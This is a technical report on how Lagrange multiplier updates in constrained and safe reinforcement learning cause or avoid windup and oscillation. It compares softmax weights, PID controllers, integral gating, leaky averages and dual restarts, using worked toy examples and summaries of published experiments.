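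Scaling by β can also amplify noise, a risk the experiments did not isolate. As an agent becomes very safe, its cost gradient shrinks and β grows. At λ = 75, the cost term then stays 75 times as long as the reward term, even if it is mostly sampling noise. Without the scaling, the cost term would shrink with its gradient. If a batch contains no cost, computing β would require dividing by zero, so an implementation needs an upper limit on β or a minimum value for the denominator.

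### Softmax weights for several constraints

Roy, Girgis and colleagues, in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, normalize the weights of several constraints together. They were training characters for video games, where a designer may want an agent to reach a goal while staying out of lava, looking at a marker and keeping its energy up. For K constraints with stored parameters z_1 to z_K, the weights are

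λ_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(a_0) + e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)),

where a_0 is a constant. The reward gets the remaining weight, λ_0 = 1 − (λ_1 + … + λ_K). This function is the softmax, and it keeps every weight between 0 and 1.

The optimal policy depends on the ratio of cost weight to reward weight, and the softmax does not bound that ratio. For each constraint, the ratio λ_k/λ_0 = e^(z_k − a_0) is an exponential multiplier. Softmax weights can therefore enforce a limit that requires a large λ*, but the ratio can also overshoot.

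Roy and colleagues pass the gradient through the softmax, which changes the speed again. With one constraint and plain gradient steps, let r be the ratio and u = r/(1 + r) the weight on cost. The slope of u with respect to z is u(1 − u), and a change in z changes r by a factor r times as large, so

Δr ≈ η r u (1 − u) (J_C − d) = η u² (J_C − d).

When u is close to 1, this is almost the basic dual update. In the toy problem, with equal starting weights, the early violation raises r to about 67. r is still 42 after 100 safe iterations and 19 after 200, so the reward's share of the objective grows from 1.5% to 2.3% and then to 5%. Even though the weight is bounded, the sum behind it can therefore take as long to unwind as before. Roy and colleagues used Adam, which would change these speeds by partly cancelling the factor u(1 − u).

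Their problem statement also requires every z_k to be at least zero. Enforcing this would stop the parameters from drifting down during safe training, but it would also impose a minimum ratio of e^(−a_0). The algorithm they list has no step that enforces the requirement.

Their first experiment imitated a very long early violation. For the first 7.5 million steps, the agent had to avoid ever touching the ground, which was impossible. A feasible limit replaced this constraint for the last 2.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, λ kept growing, the error of the networks that predict future reward and cost diverged, and performance collapsed. With softmax weights, the weights and the prediction error stayed bounded. The bounded weights may also have helped the agent keep exploring, because SAC, the underlying algorithm, adds a small bonus for random actions that becomes negligible next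 to an unbounded penalty. The experiment is good evidence that normalization prevents instability, but it included no agent with a capped λ, so it cannot show whether a simple cap would have worked as well.

Normalized multipliers still needed fresh cost measurements. In preliminary experiments, updating the multipliers frequently from a large set of transitions, many from older policies, caused significant overshoot. Roy and colleagues settled on one update per 2,000 steps in this environment, using only the latest 2,000 transitions.

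With several constraints, the reward can lose most of its weight before any single constraint dominates. If five constraints and the reward all have equal parameters, the reward gets one sixth of the total weight. Agents trained with only one of the constraints learned to meet it and reach the goal. An agent trained with all five met every constraint but failed the navigation task entirely, even after 10 million steps. Its policy was over-conservative, but not necessarily because of a multiplier left high by past violations. Roy and colleagues explain that the agent settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a constraint.

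They fixed this by making success a constraint as well, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The weight on this constraint rises while the agent fails, which counteracts the pressure from the other five constraints. In the best version, called a bootstrap constraint, the ordinary reward is multiplied by its own weight or the success constraint's weight, whichever is larger. The agent then learned faster, because the reward gives it feedback on every step towards the goal, and it completed the task while meeting all the constraints. The method also worked in a much larger game world with four constraints and a success requirement of 80%, after up to 50 million steps. The designer has to choose a success rate that is compatible with the other limits. If no such rate exists, the success weight keeps rising too, and the agent may violate the safety constraints to reach its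 goals.

Because softmax weights share a fixed total, a constraint can also lose weight while it is still violated. *World Models as Adversaries*, a later paper on motion planning (2026), gives softmax weights to several safety measures and a progress term. It proves that its update raises the weight of each measure whose violation exceeds the weighted average of them all, counting progress as zero, and lowers the rest. Suppose progress and two safety measures have equal weights, and the safety measures exceed their limits by 30 and 6. The average is 12, so the second measure loses weight despite its violation. The update that Roy and colleagues list would raise the parameters for both measures, because it depends only on each constraint's own violation.

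The paper describes its softmax weights as a bounded stand-in for the largest violation. It applies complementary slackness, the rule that a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, to ordinary non-negative multipliers rather than to these weights. Softmax weights can approach zero but never reach it, so a constraint that no longer matters keeps some influence on the policy.

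## Gating the integral: PID control, integral separation and conditional integration

A change of variable alters how λ is computed from its stored sum, but early violations still enter that sum in full. Other methods explicitly treat the multiplier update as a controller. Some add terms alongside the integral, and some stop the integral from growing at certain times.

### A proportional term beside the integral

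In 2020, Stooke and colleagues replaced the basic dual update with a full PID rule, that is, one with proportional, integral and derivative terms. With the error e = J_C − d, it is

I ← max(0, I + e),

λ ← max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)),

where J_C,prev is an earlier cost measurement. The program cuts the integral off at zero but sets no upper limit on it. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the basic dual update with step size K_I. The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears with it. The derivative term responds only to rising costs, so it can raise λ before the agent reaches the limit.

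The main purpose was to stop oscillation. Under the basic dual update, the violation determines how fast λ changes, and λ determines how fast the policy changes. The violation therefore sets the policy's acceleration, as a spring does for a weight. For a policy with a single parameter x and a violation g(x) = J_C − d, small continuous steps give

ẍ + A ẋ + α g(x) g′(x) = 0,

where the dots are rates of change over training, α is the multiplier's step size, and the friction A comes from the curvature of the Lagrangian. Raising α is like fitting a stiffer spring, which makes the swings faster and shorter. A proportional term of strength β changes the friction from A to A + β g′(x)². The added part cannot be negative, so it can only help the oscillation die out.

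The proportional term also changes when λ peaks. As long as neither cut-off applies and K_D is zero, λ changes in each iteration by

K_I e + K_P (e − e_prev).

λ can therefore fall while the agent is still over the limit, provided the violation is shrinking fast enough. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, which Stooke and colleagues used for the four-legged robot's button task, it falls whenever the violation shrinks by more than about 1% in an iteration. If the violation goes from 75 to 60, λ drops by 14.4, whereas the basic update would raise it by 0.6. Sohrabi and colleagues call this the optimistic phase. Their reasoning is that rapid progress indicates that the multiplier is already large enough. In practice λ responds less sharply than this, because Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional term with a running average that kept 95% of its old value at each iteration.

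None of this changes the integral, which still peaks when the agent becomes safe and still unwinds by at most d per iteration. Once the cost is under the limit, the proportional term lowers λ by K_P (d − J_C), which is at most K_P d. At zero cost, unwinding the integral lowers λ by K_I d per iteration. The proportional term therefore lowers λ by no more than K_P/K_I such iterations would, or 100 iterations with the gains above.

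In the toy problem with a slow learner, the cost stays at 100 for 100 iterations whatever λ is, so the integral's contribution still reaches 75. With the proportional term, λ then starts falling from 50 instead of 75, and the return at that point is 1 instead of 0.7.

### What a faster integral does to reward

A large integral gain K_I unwinds λ quickly. Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude for a four-legged robot moving to goals, with a cost limit of 50. With integral control alone, the cost oscillations became shorter and smaller as K_I grew, and eventually disappeared, but the return also fell at the largest gains.

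They traced the loss in the button task, where a gain of 0.1 made λ swing between its extremes. With a proportional term and a gain of 0.001, λ held fairly steady despite noisy cost measurements, so the agent could learn from reward in every iteration instead of only when λ was low.

In the goal task, a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 removed most of the oscillation at every K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for K_I up to about 0.1. Stooke and colleagues also added up the violations over each training run, in four tasks with four runs per setting. The proportional term reduced this total in all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. At higher K_I, the fast integral dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

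The derivative term removed the initial overshoot in cost in the button task. It also made costs rise more gradually after the experimenters relaxed a limit. For example, when they raised the limit for a point-like robot from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps, the robot took longer to use the new allowance. Stooke and colleagues regard this gradual rise as useful for systems that people monitor during training. It is a drawback for an over-conservative agent, whose cost has to rise before it can earn more reward, because the derivative term responds to rising cost by increasing λ.

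These experiments are good evidence that a proportional term damps oscillation without the loss of reward that a very fast integral causes. They don't test a remedy for windup, since every run started from a randomly initialized agent and had no upper bound on the integral.

### Integral separation

Peng and colleagues addressed the unbounded integral directly. Their constraint limits the probability of any unsafe event within a fixed number of steps. In this report's notation, the cost J_C is the share of simulated trajectories that become unsafe, and a 99.9% safety requirement means d = 0.001.

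The integral unwinds slowly at such a limit. If all trajectories are safe, the error is −0.001, so the integral falls by 0.001 per iteration. If half of them are unsafe, it rises by 0.499, and undoing that takes 499 iterations in which every trajectory is safe. The proportional term does little to lower λ. With Peng and colleagues' gain of 15, it adds about 7.5 to λ when half the trajectories are unsafe but subtracts only 0.015 when all of them are safe.

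Their remedy, integral separation, is a gate that slows or stops the integral while the violation is large:

I ← max(0, I + K_S e),

λ ← max(0, K_P e + K_I I),

where K_S = 0 if e > ε₁, K_S = β if ε₂ < e ≤ ε₁, and K_S = 1 if e ≤ ε₂. They also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ. The method first appeared in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which already gave less overshoot and less conservatism as the reasons for the gate.

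With their settings of β = 0.3, ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.05, the gate works like this at the 99.9% requirement:

| Unsafe trajectories | Integration speed | Most the integral can gain per iteration | Safe iterations needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.1% to 20.1% | 30% | 0.06 | 60 |
| Up to 5.1% | full | 0.05 | 50 |
| No gate, all unsafe | full | 0.999 | 999 |

The integral always includes negative errors in full, so the gate slows only its rise and does not bound it. If 20% of trajectories stayed unsafe for 100 iterations, the integral would reach about 6 and then take about 6,000 safe iterations to return to zero. The gate therefore works best when the policy passes quickly through moderate violations.

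#### The car-following experiments

Peng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, whose speed varies at random. The gap must stay above 2 metres for 40 steps, or 4 seconds, with 90% probability in one version and 99.9% in the other. In each iteration the algorithm simulates 4,096 trajectories with a known model of the cars, so the stricter version allows about four unsafe ones.

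They compared the gated method with two simpler ones over five runs each. A purely proportional penalty met neither requirement at a gain of 12 or 80, and the larger gain also made training oscillate. The basic dual update roughly met the requirements but oscillated at the 90% level and earned less reward than the gated method. Only the proportional penalty with a gain of 12 earned more reward than the gated method, and it did so by breaking the limit.

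This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the gate, because the gated method also had a proportional term and an integral gain of 0.6, while the dual update had a step size of 18, the best value in preliminary tests.

A second experiment compared the proportional-integral method with and without the gate at the 99.9% level, starting from five policies deliberately chosen to be unsafe. Without the gate, the reward stayed poor long after the policy had become safe. With the gate, the integral stayed small and this did not happen.

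The integral gain explains why the ungated agents could not recover in time. At a gain of 0.6, the integral lowers λ by 0.0006 per iteration, so lowering it by 1 takes about 1,670 iterations. In a separate test at the same level, the gated method reached the required safety in about 250 iterations.

This ablation is the most direct evidence in safe RL that windup causes over-conservatism and that an anti-windup rule prevents it. It changed only the gate, and it recorded the integral as well as the reward. But it covers one simple task with a known model, and the starting policies made a large early violation certain, so an agent that starts out moderately unsafe has less to gain from the gate.

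Peng and colleagues also varied the gains at the 90% level, changing K_P and K_I by a factor of 16 each and β from 0.1 to 0.5, but kept the two thresholds fixed. Average safety stayed between 88.2% and 91.6%, and average reward between 21.3 and 23.0, although safety varied widely among the runs with the largest K_P. They then trained a policy for a real wheeled robot, with a 99% requirement and a slightly different gate. The robot avoided a moving obstacle in five scenarios, including two in which the obstacle behaved aggressively. They did not run an ungated policy on the robot.

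### How a gate can make a violation permanent

While the gate is closed, only the proportional term can raise λ. If that term is too weak to bring the violation below the threshold, the gate never opens.

Suppose that, in the toy problem, the gate blocks integration whenever the cost is more than 50 over the limit of 25, and that K_P = 0.005. The first policy has a cost of 100, which is 75 over the limit, so λ = 0.005 × 75 = 0.375. The best policy for any λ up to 0.5 has a cost of 100, so the policy does not change, the violation stays at 75 and the gate stays closed. The agent keeps its return of 100 at four times the allowed cost however long training lasts. The basic dual update would have raised λ above 0.5 in its first iteration.

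A gain of 0.01 raises λ to 0.75. If the policy immediately moves to the best response, its cost falls to 44.4, which is 19.4 over the limit, and the gate opens. This escape is not yet reliable, because the proportional term shrinks with the violation. On the next update λ drops to 0.39, the policy returns to a cost of 100, and the gate closes again. After a few rounds, the cost alternates between 25 and 100.

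Real policies change gradually. Suppose instead that the cost moves a tenth of the way towards that of the best policy in each iteration. With a gain of 0.01, λ then falls as the cost falls, and the two settle at 0.557 and 80.7. This cost is 55.7 over the limit, so the gate has never opened. A larger gain does better:

| Proportional gain | λ at a cost of 100 | Final cost (limit 25) | Gate at the end |
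|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.375 | 100 | closed |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 80.7 | closed |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 25 | open |

The gate opens if the proportional term is still strong enough to keep lowering the cost when the violation reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 50, the cost is 75, and the best policy has this cost when the weight is √(25/75) = 0.577. The gain must therefore exceed 0.577/50, or 0.0115. In general, the weight needed at the threshold is never larger than λ*, because each unit of cost removed loses more return as the cost approaches the limit. A gain above λ*/ε₁ is therefore enough, provided training finds good policies. In the toy problem, λ*/ε₁ is 0.02.

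The designer doesn't know λ*, but can substitute the upper bound used for caps. In the toy problem, the idle policy gives a bound of 2, which leads to a gain of 0.04.

The gate is very effective when the gain is large enough. In an example with a gain of 0.02, the early violation lasts 100 iterations regardless of λ, and the policy then adapts gradually as above. With the gate, λ stays at 1.5 during the violation and later peaks at about 2.5. The cost dips to about 13 and returns to near 25 about 40 iterations after the policy first responds. Without the gate, the integral would have reached 75 and taken about 300 iterations to unwind.

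Peng and colleagues' proportional gain of 15 keeps λ at 3 or more whenever their gate is fully closed. That was evidently enough for the car, but it may not be enough in another task, especially one with larger rewards, because λ* grows with the scale of the rewards.

A designer can avoid the trap by slowing the integral above the threshold without stopping it. If the toy gate lets through a tenth of the violation, λ passes 0.5 in the second iteration even with a proportional gain of 0.005. But some windup returns, because 100 iterations of early violation make the integral add 7.5 to λ, which takes roughly 30 iterations to unwind. A violation ten times as long brings back the full 75.

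The gate also fails to cap λ when no policy can meet the cost limit but some come close. If every policy in the toy problem has an unavoidable cost of 30, the safest ones are only 5 over the limit, so the gate stays open for them and the integral grows without bound.

### Freezing the integral at the bounds

Integral separation turns the integral on or off based on the size of the error. *BCPPO* instead uses conditional integration, which does so based on whether the output is at a bound. BCPPO is a version of PPO that trains five networks to predict cost and penalizes actions on which their predictions differ. λ multiplies both this penalty and the ordinary cost, so both disappear when λ is zero.

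The controller first computes a trial integral and a trial multiplier:

Ĩ = I + e,

u = λ + K_P e + K_I Ĩ + K_D (e − e_prev),

and then clips u to between 0 and λ_max = 50 to get the new λ. The program stores Ĩ unless u is outside this range and the error would push it further out. It also clips the stored integral when the error reverses while λ is at a bound.

Unlike the rule of Stooke and colleagues, this update adds to the old λ, so λ itself accumulates. The term labelled proportional is therefore an ordinary dual update with step size K_P, and the term labelled integral sums I, which is already a sum. Above its lower bound, λ cannot settle until I returns to zero. If I = 10 and the cost is exactly at the limit, λ still rises by 0.2 per iteration with the paper's K_I of 0.02.

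λ can even go on rising after the agent becomes safe. The experiments measured cost per step, with a limit of 0.65 in the navigation tasks and K_P = 0.2. At zero cost, the first term lowers λ by 0.13 per iteration, but an inner sum of 10 initially adds more than that. Leaving the derivative term aside, λ keeps rising for five more iterations before it starts to fall. The freeze does not prevent this, because it acts only when λ is at a bound. A cap of 50 would not have helped much in the toy problem either, where unwinding from 50 to 1.1 takes about 200 iterations.

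#### What happened without the freeze

The paper includes an ablation in which the program always accumulates the integral but still clips λ. The agents trained for 500,000 steps with five random seeds on three tasks. The tail cost is the average cost of the worst 5% of evaluation episodes, which here means the worst of 20:

| Task | Return with / without freeze | Mean cost with / without | Tail cost with / without |
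|---|---|---|---|
| Button1 (pressing buttons) | 16.35 / 14.40 | 0.285 / 0.452 | 0.414 / 0.668 |
| Push1 (pushing a box) | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.290 / 0.329 | 0.515 / 0.554 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 851 / 340 | 0.007 / 0.008 | 0.007 / 0.008 |

Mean cost stayed below the limit (0.65 for the first two tasks and about 0.016 for Hopper) in every case. The largest change was in the tail cost on Button1. Results with and without the freeze overlap across seeds (standard deviations of 0.325 and 0.165, respectively), and the paper does not claim statistical significance.

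On Button1, removing the freeze made the agents less safe and slightly reduced their reward. Windup at the lower bound explains the higher cost better than the usual kind of windup does, because it delays the rise of λ when violations start. If the freeze had been preventing the usual kind, removing it should have left λ too high, making the agents safer and causing them to earn less reward.

Suppose the agent spends 100 iterations at a cost of 0.15, which is 0.5 below the limit. Without the freeze, the integral falls to −50. If the cost then jumps to 1.65, each iteration adds 1 to the integral, and with the paper's gains λ stays at zero for about 40 iterations. With the freeze, the integral stays at zero through the safe period and λ rises at the first violation.

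The λ values logged in the main experiments support this reading. On Button1, λ was positive in 7.6% of the logged policy updates, so it spent nearly all of training at its lower bound. The share was 14.2% across all five tasks and 0.1% for the four-legged Ant robot. These figures come from runs of 1 million steps with the freeze in place, and the ablation runs may have behaved differently. The lower return on Button1 doesn't fit the explanation, since agents with too small a penalty should, if anything, get a higher return. But the difference of about 2 is small compared with the standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.9. On Push1, cost and return both rose without the freeze, as expected from windup at the lower bound.

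The paper suggests comparing records of the integral and λ from runs with and without the freeze, which could settle the question. The ablation alone gives weak evidence that freezing the integral improves safety, and almost none about whether it cures over-conservatism.

### Feeding the clipped multiplier back

*SPPID* uses a form of back-calculation. For a Lagrange multiplier, the computed output may be negative, while the actual one stops at zero. Written as discrete steps, the rule for an inequality constraint is

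λ = max(0, I + K_P e),

I ← I + K (λ − I),

with K between 0 and 1. While λ is positive, λ − I equals K_P e, so the integral grows by K K_P e, as in the basic dual update with that step size. When λ is zero, the integral shrinks by the fraction K in each iteration. It approaches zero but never becomes negative.

In the earlier toy example, where the limit is 120 and the policy's cost is 100, let K_P = K = 0.1 and I start at 1. Then λ is immediately zero, and I falls to 0.005 after 50 iterations. If the cost then rises to 140, λ immediately becomes 2.

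The rule clips λ only at zero, so it feeds nothing back when λ is too high. In the toy problem with a limit of 25 and a slow learner, the same gains take the integral to 75, as the basic dual update would, and it then falls by at most 0.25 per iteration. A designer would have to add a cap on λ for protection at the upper end, and the integral would then drift towards the cap and stop there.

#### What the paper proves

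The rule has much stronger theory than the others in this section. *SPPID* proves that, in continuous time, the equilibria of the update are exactly the points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. At such a point, the constraints hold, the multipliers are non-negative, complementary slackness holds, and the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the parameters is zero. This result does not require convexity, but it does not show that training reaches such a point.

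The parameters and multipliers converge to the set of these points from any start, for any positive gains, if the objective to be minimized and the inequality constraints are convex, any equality constraints are linear, and some point strictly satisfies every inequality. Under further conditions on the solution, the paper proves that the distance to it shrinks at least linearly at first and exponentially later. λ can still unwind slowly under this guarantee, since a fall of 0.25 per iteration is linear.

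Policy training does not meet these conditions. Return is not a concave function of a neural network's weights, the algorithm takes discrete steps, and it estimates gradients from noisy batches. The paper's numerical examples are optimization, game and control problems, not reinforcement learning tasks.

One of its results does show why the proportional term matters without convexity. In an example with an equality constraint, one parameter x must be zero although the objective improves as x moves away from zero. With the paper's numbers and no derivative term, x follows

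ẍ + (4k_P − 1) ẋ + 4k_I x = 0,

which has the same form as the oscillator described earlier. Without the proportional term, the friction is −1, so every swing is larger than the last. No integral gain can fix this, because k_I changes only the stiffness of the spring. A proportional gain above 0.25 makes the friction positive, and x settles at zero. For equality constraints in general, the paper proves that a large enough proportional gain makes convergence from nearby points exponential, under standard conditions on the solution.

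The theory does not cover the derivative term for a cost limit. The derivative of the constraint depends on how fast the parameters are moving, which depends on λ, which depends on the derivative. One can solve this loop explicitly for an equality constraint, but the cut-off at zero complicates the inequality case, which *SPPID* leaves open. The PID rule of Stooke and colleagues does use a derivative term for a cost limit, and *SPPID* describes that rule as a heuristic supported by experiments.

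## Forgetting past violations: running averages and resets

A gate keeps large violations out of the integral. Other methods add every violation to the integral and discard it later, gradually or all at once.

### An averaged integral

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, kept the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues but replaced its running sum with a running average. With the error e = J_C − d and a weight w between 0 and 1, the integral becomes

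I ← I + w (e − I).

Their reason is that with a tight limit and an unsafe initial policy, the errors are large and the ordinary integral grows quickly. An average cannot exceed the largest error in it, however long the violation lasts. The influence of an old violation also fades, halving about every 14 iterations when w = 0.05.

The rule is part of an agent called CDMPO, which also has other safety measures. At each step, the agent draws several candidate actions from its policy network and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Training also deliberately biases the cost predictions upwards for the current policy's actions. In two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, CDMPO had the highest return of six methods and fewer violations during training.

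To isolate the effect of the multiplier rule, Zhang and colleagues trained agents with three versions of the rule on one task, in which a car drives to goals. With the ordinary PID rule, the agent often exceeded the limit and its return was erratic. With only a proportional term, the return was poor. With the averaged version, the agent met the limit and achieved a good return.

This is some evidence that averaging steadies λ, but not that it fixes over-conservatism. If the ordinary integral had kept λ too high, the agent would have been too cautious. Instead, it violated the limit frequently, which looks more like oscillation. The paper attributes the proportional version's poor return to its steady-state error, but that doesn't fit well either, since a proportional penalty leaves the cost above the limit, where the return should be higher.

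The paper's algorithm listing also differs from the equations in its text. The listing adds only the positive part of e − I, so the integral could rise but never fall. In the toy problem with λ = 0.1 × I, a long early violation would then leave λ permanently at 7.5, with a return of 6.7 out of a possible 50. The equations describe a true average, which the rest of this section uses.

### The violation that an average needs

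An ordinary integral stops changing when the error is zero. An averaged one stops when I = e. If λ = K × I, then at rest

λ = K (J_C − d), so J_C − d = λ/K.

Any positive λ therefore requires a lasting violation. In the toy problem with K = 0.1, the best policy for a given λ has a cost of 25/λ², so λ settles where λ = 0.1 × (25/λ² − 25). This gives λ = 0.86 and a cost of 33.6 instead of 25. Adding a proportional term only changes K to K_P + K_I, because in the long run the averaged integral is also a proportional penalty with a delay.

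Multiplying the averaging rule by K shows how it relates to the basic dual update. With η = wK, and leaving out the cut-off at zero, it becomes

λ ← (1 − w) λ + η (J_C − d).

This is the basic update with a leak: λ loses a fraction w of its value in every iteration. Here is the toy problem with the slow learner again, whose cost stays at 100 for the first 100 iterations, with η = 0.01 throughout:

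| Leak per iteration (w) | Peak λ | Iterations until λ falls to 1.1 | Final cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 302 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 71 | 252 | 25.1 |
| 1% | 48 | 106 | 26.0 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 11 | 33.6 |

A 1% leak cuts the unwinding time by about two thirds but leaves the agent 4% over the limit. The reduction is larger when the early violation lasts longer. After 1,000 iterations at a cost of 100, the basic update would need about 3,000 iterations to unwind, while the update with a 1% leak would need about 140.

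The remaining violation is proportional to λ, so a leak that is harmless in one task can be serious in a task with a larger λ*. A designer could compensate by training against a stricter limit. With K = 0.1, a training limit of 15 makes the toy agent settle at exactly 25. But the limit has to be lowered by λ*/K, so the designer again needs to know λ*.

### A quadratic penalty on the multiplier

Some theoretical papers arrive at the same leak from another direction. They add (ξ/2)λ² to the objective that the multiplier minimizes, which penalizes large multipliers. (The augmented Lagrangian has a quadratic penalty too, but on the violation.) A gradient step then gives

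λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d − ξλ)).

The leak is w = ηξ, and the violation at rest is ξλ.

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) uses this update for environments whose rewards, costs and dynamics change between episodes. In some episodes there may be no policy that meets the limit with room to spare, so λ* has no finite bound from which to set a cap. The penalty still keeps the multiplier stable. If the designer knows a slack that is available in every episode, the method replaces the penalty with a cap of twice the slack bound.

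Their ξ shrinks as the planned number of episodes grows, so the lasting violation shrinks too. For environments with a linear structure, they prove that the total violation over M episodes grows no faster than about M^(3/4) if the total amount of change stays fixed. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore falls, but halving it takes 16 times as many episodes.

A leak also keeps λ finite when the limit is infeasible. In the infeasible version of the toy problem, where every policy has an unavoidable cost of 30, a 1% leak stops λ at about 5.8. The cost is then 30.8 and the return is 8.7.

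Barreau and Shen (2025), in *A Control Perspective on Training PINNs*, found a similar benefit outside reinforcement learning. They trained networks to fit measurements while obeying a physical law, with a learned weight on the error in obeying the law. This error cannot be negative, so its ordinary integral never falls, just as a multiplier never falls when the cost limit is zero. In their small numerical example, the ordinary integral worked well when the law was correct, but the leaky integral did better when the measurements contradicted the law.

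Averaging towards the error causes the lasting violation. *SPPID* avoids this with a back-calculation rule that averages towards the clipped multiplier, so when λ is positive, its integral stops changing only at zero violation. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) similarly updates its stored multiplier using the gap between that multiplier and a projected one.

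### Smoothing the cost estimate

A running average can also go in front of the integral. The program then smooths the measured cost,

ĉ ← ĉ + a (J_C − ĉ),

and uses ĉ − d in the ordinary dual update. The formula looks the same as the averaged integral, but a running sum still follows it. At rest the smoothed cost equals the limit, so there is no lasting violation. The sum also remembers everything, so there is no protection against windup.

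Smoothing does reduce noise. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) needed it in *Balancing Act*, where they removed most of a network's parameters and limited how much more accuracy any group could lose than the network as a whole. In one image-recognition task, each of the 100 classes was a group, so a training batch held only a few images per class. They therefore estimated each class's accuracy from its most recent examples across several batches.

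For an older method that constrains the loss of each group, this reduced the worst class's excess loss of accuracy on the training data from 9.8 to 5.7 percentage points. For Hashemizadeh and colleagues' own method, the reduction was much smaller, from 1.7 to 1.6 points, both within the tolerance of 2. But they note that a longer memory biases the estimate towards old measurements.

In safe RL, that bias can make windup worse. When the slow learner's true cost drops from 100 to almost zero, the smoothed cost, with a = 0.05, takes 27 iterations to fall to the limit. Meanwhile, λ keeps rising, from 75 to about 82. Unwinding takes about 75 iterations longer than without smoothing. At the end of unwinding, the smoothed cost also lags behind the rise in true cost, so λ falls below 0.5 and the agent briefly returns to a cost of 100.

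The delay matters less if the program smooths only the proportional term, as Sohrabi and colleagues do in their controller, νPI. The integral still adds up the unsmoothed errors, so it responds without delay. In a task that required a classifier to give ten groups of people positive predictions equally often, an unsmoothed proportional term amplified the noise and made the multipliers unstable. When the term used a running average that kept 99% of its old value at each update, the multipliers settled faster than under the basic dual update.

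### Dual restarts

A more drastic way to forget is to delete the whole sum. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, set the multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint is met. In this report's notation, their rule is

λ ← λ + η (J_C − d) if J_C > d, and λ ← 0 otherwise.

They call this a dual restart. They were training image classifiers under limits on density, and windup made the networks sparser than required. They had no use for the extra sparsity, and it made the classifiers worse.

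They also give a theoretical reason for restarts. For a fixed policy or network, the Lagrangian J_R − λ(J_C − d) is linear in λ, so the multiplier that minimizes it is zero when J_C < d and infinite when J_C > d. A program can't use an infinite multiplier, so a restart applies the exact best response when the constraint is satisfied and an ordinary gradient step when it is violated.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues tested the rule on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with density limits of 30% and 70%. Density fell well below both limits without restarts but stayed close to them with restarts, so training could focus on accuracy sooner. After each restart, density rose a little until the multiplier had grown back. They accept these small violations and report that their networks end within about one percentage point of the limit. In their largest experiment, on the ImageNet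 photographs, all eight constrained networks finished 0.2 to 1.4 points over their limits.

Sohrabi and colleagues later compared restarts with νPI. Each layer of their classifier had a density limit of 30%:

| Multiplier update | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Layer densities compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic dual update | 92.0% | 84.1% | 27.8 to 5.2 points under |
| Basic update with restarts | 95.0% | 85.3% | 0 to 1.2 points over |
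| νPI | 95.1% | 86.2% | 1.7 points under to 0.1 over |

Both remedies removed nearly all the overshoot. νPI never has to discard the sum of past violations because it has a proportional term, but the gain on that term needs tuning. A larger gain reduces the overshoot, but past a certain point the network's density stays above its limit. Final density rose steadily with the gain, so a designer can find a good value by repeatedly halving the search range.

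### Resets at a limit that still binds

A reset is ideal for a constraint that has stopped binding, because λ* is then zero and the reset moves λ there in one step.

If λ* is positive, the reset removes a penalty that the agent still needs. The multiplier can return to λ* only through new violations. Each unit of excess cost adds η to λ, so these violations must total λ*/η, which in the toy problem is 1/0.01 = 100 units of excess cost per reset.

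This can be worthwhile. When the slow learner responds, with λ at 75, a reset sets λ to zero and the cost returns to 100. If the policy adapts immediately from then on, the cost falls to 44.4, 28 and 26.3 in the next three iterations. It approaches the limit of 25 from above without reaching it, so no second reset follows. The agent avoids 300 iterations of lost return in exchange for a few iterations of violation.

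The bargain is much worse when the policy always responds late. Suppose it responds to the value that λ had 10 iterations earlier. With η = 0.01, one cycle looks like this:

| Iteration | Cost | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 100 | rises to 8.25 |
| 12 | 44.4 | 8.4 |
| 13 | 11.1 | 0 (reset) |
| 14 to 23 | falls from 4.9 to 0.4 | 0 |
| 24 | 100 | 0.75 (new cycle) |

The policy reacts to the high multiplier after the program has reset it, and reacts to the reset 10 iterations after that. The cost is above the limit in 12 of every 23 iterations and averages 51, twice the limit. Without resets, the delayed policy also oscillates, but its cost is above the limit only about a quarter of the time and averages about 23. With a delayed policy, resets raise the average cost for the same reason that a low cap does.

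#### False resets

Density is easy to constrain because a program can calculate it from the network's parameters, but a policy's cost has to be estimated from a limited number of episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 22, the average over a batch of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 5.

With that much noise, resets prevent the toy agent from settling. Suppose that its policy adapts immediately and that λ has climbed to 0.94, where the true cost is 28. The estimated cost is still at or below 25 in about 27% of batches, and each time the program resets λ to zero. This probability approaches one half as λ nears λ*. Resets therefore occur every four or five iterations, and the average cost is in the mid-40s, even with no delay in the policy. The basic dual update would lower λ by only a few hundredths after a low estimate.

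According to Sohrabi and colleagues, noise, rounding errors and temporary satisfaction (as in the delayed example) can each make a constraint appear to have slack when it has none. They demonstrated the problem on a simple classifier in which some constraints hold with equality at the solution. Restarts made the multipliers oscillate, and of the updates they compared, only νPI converged to the correct values.

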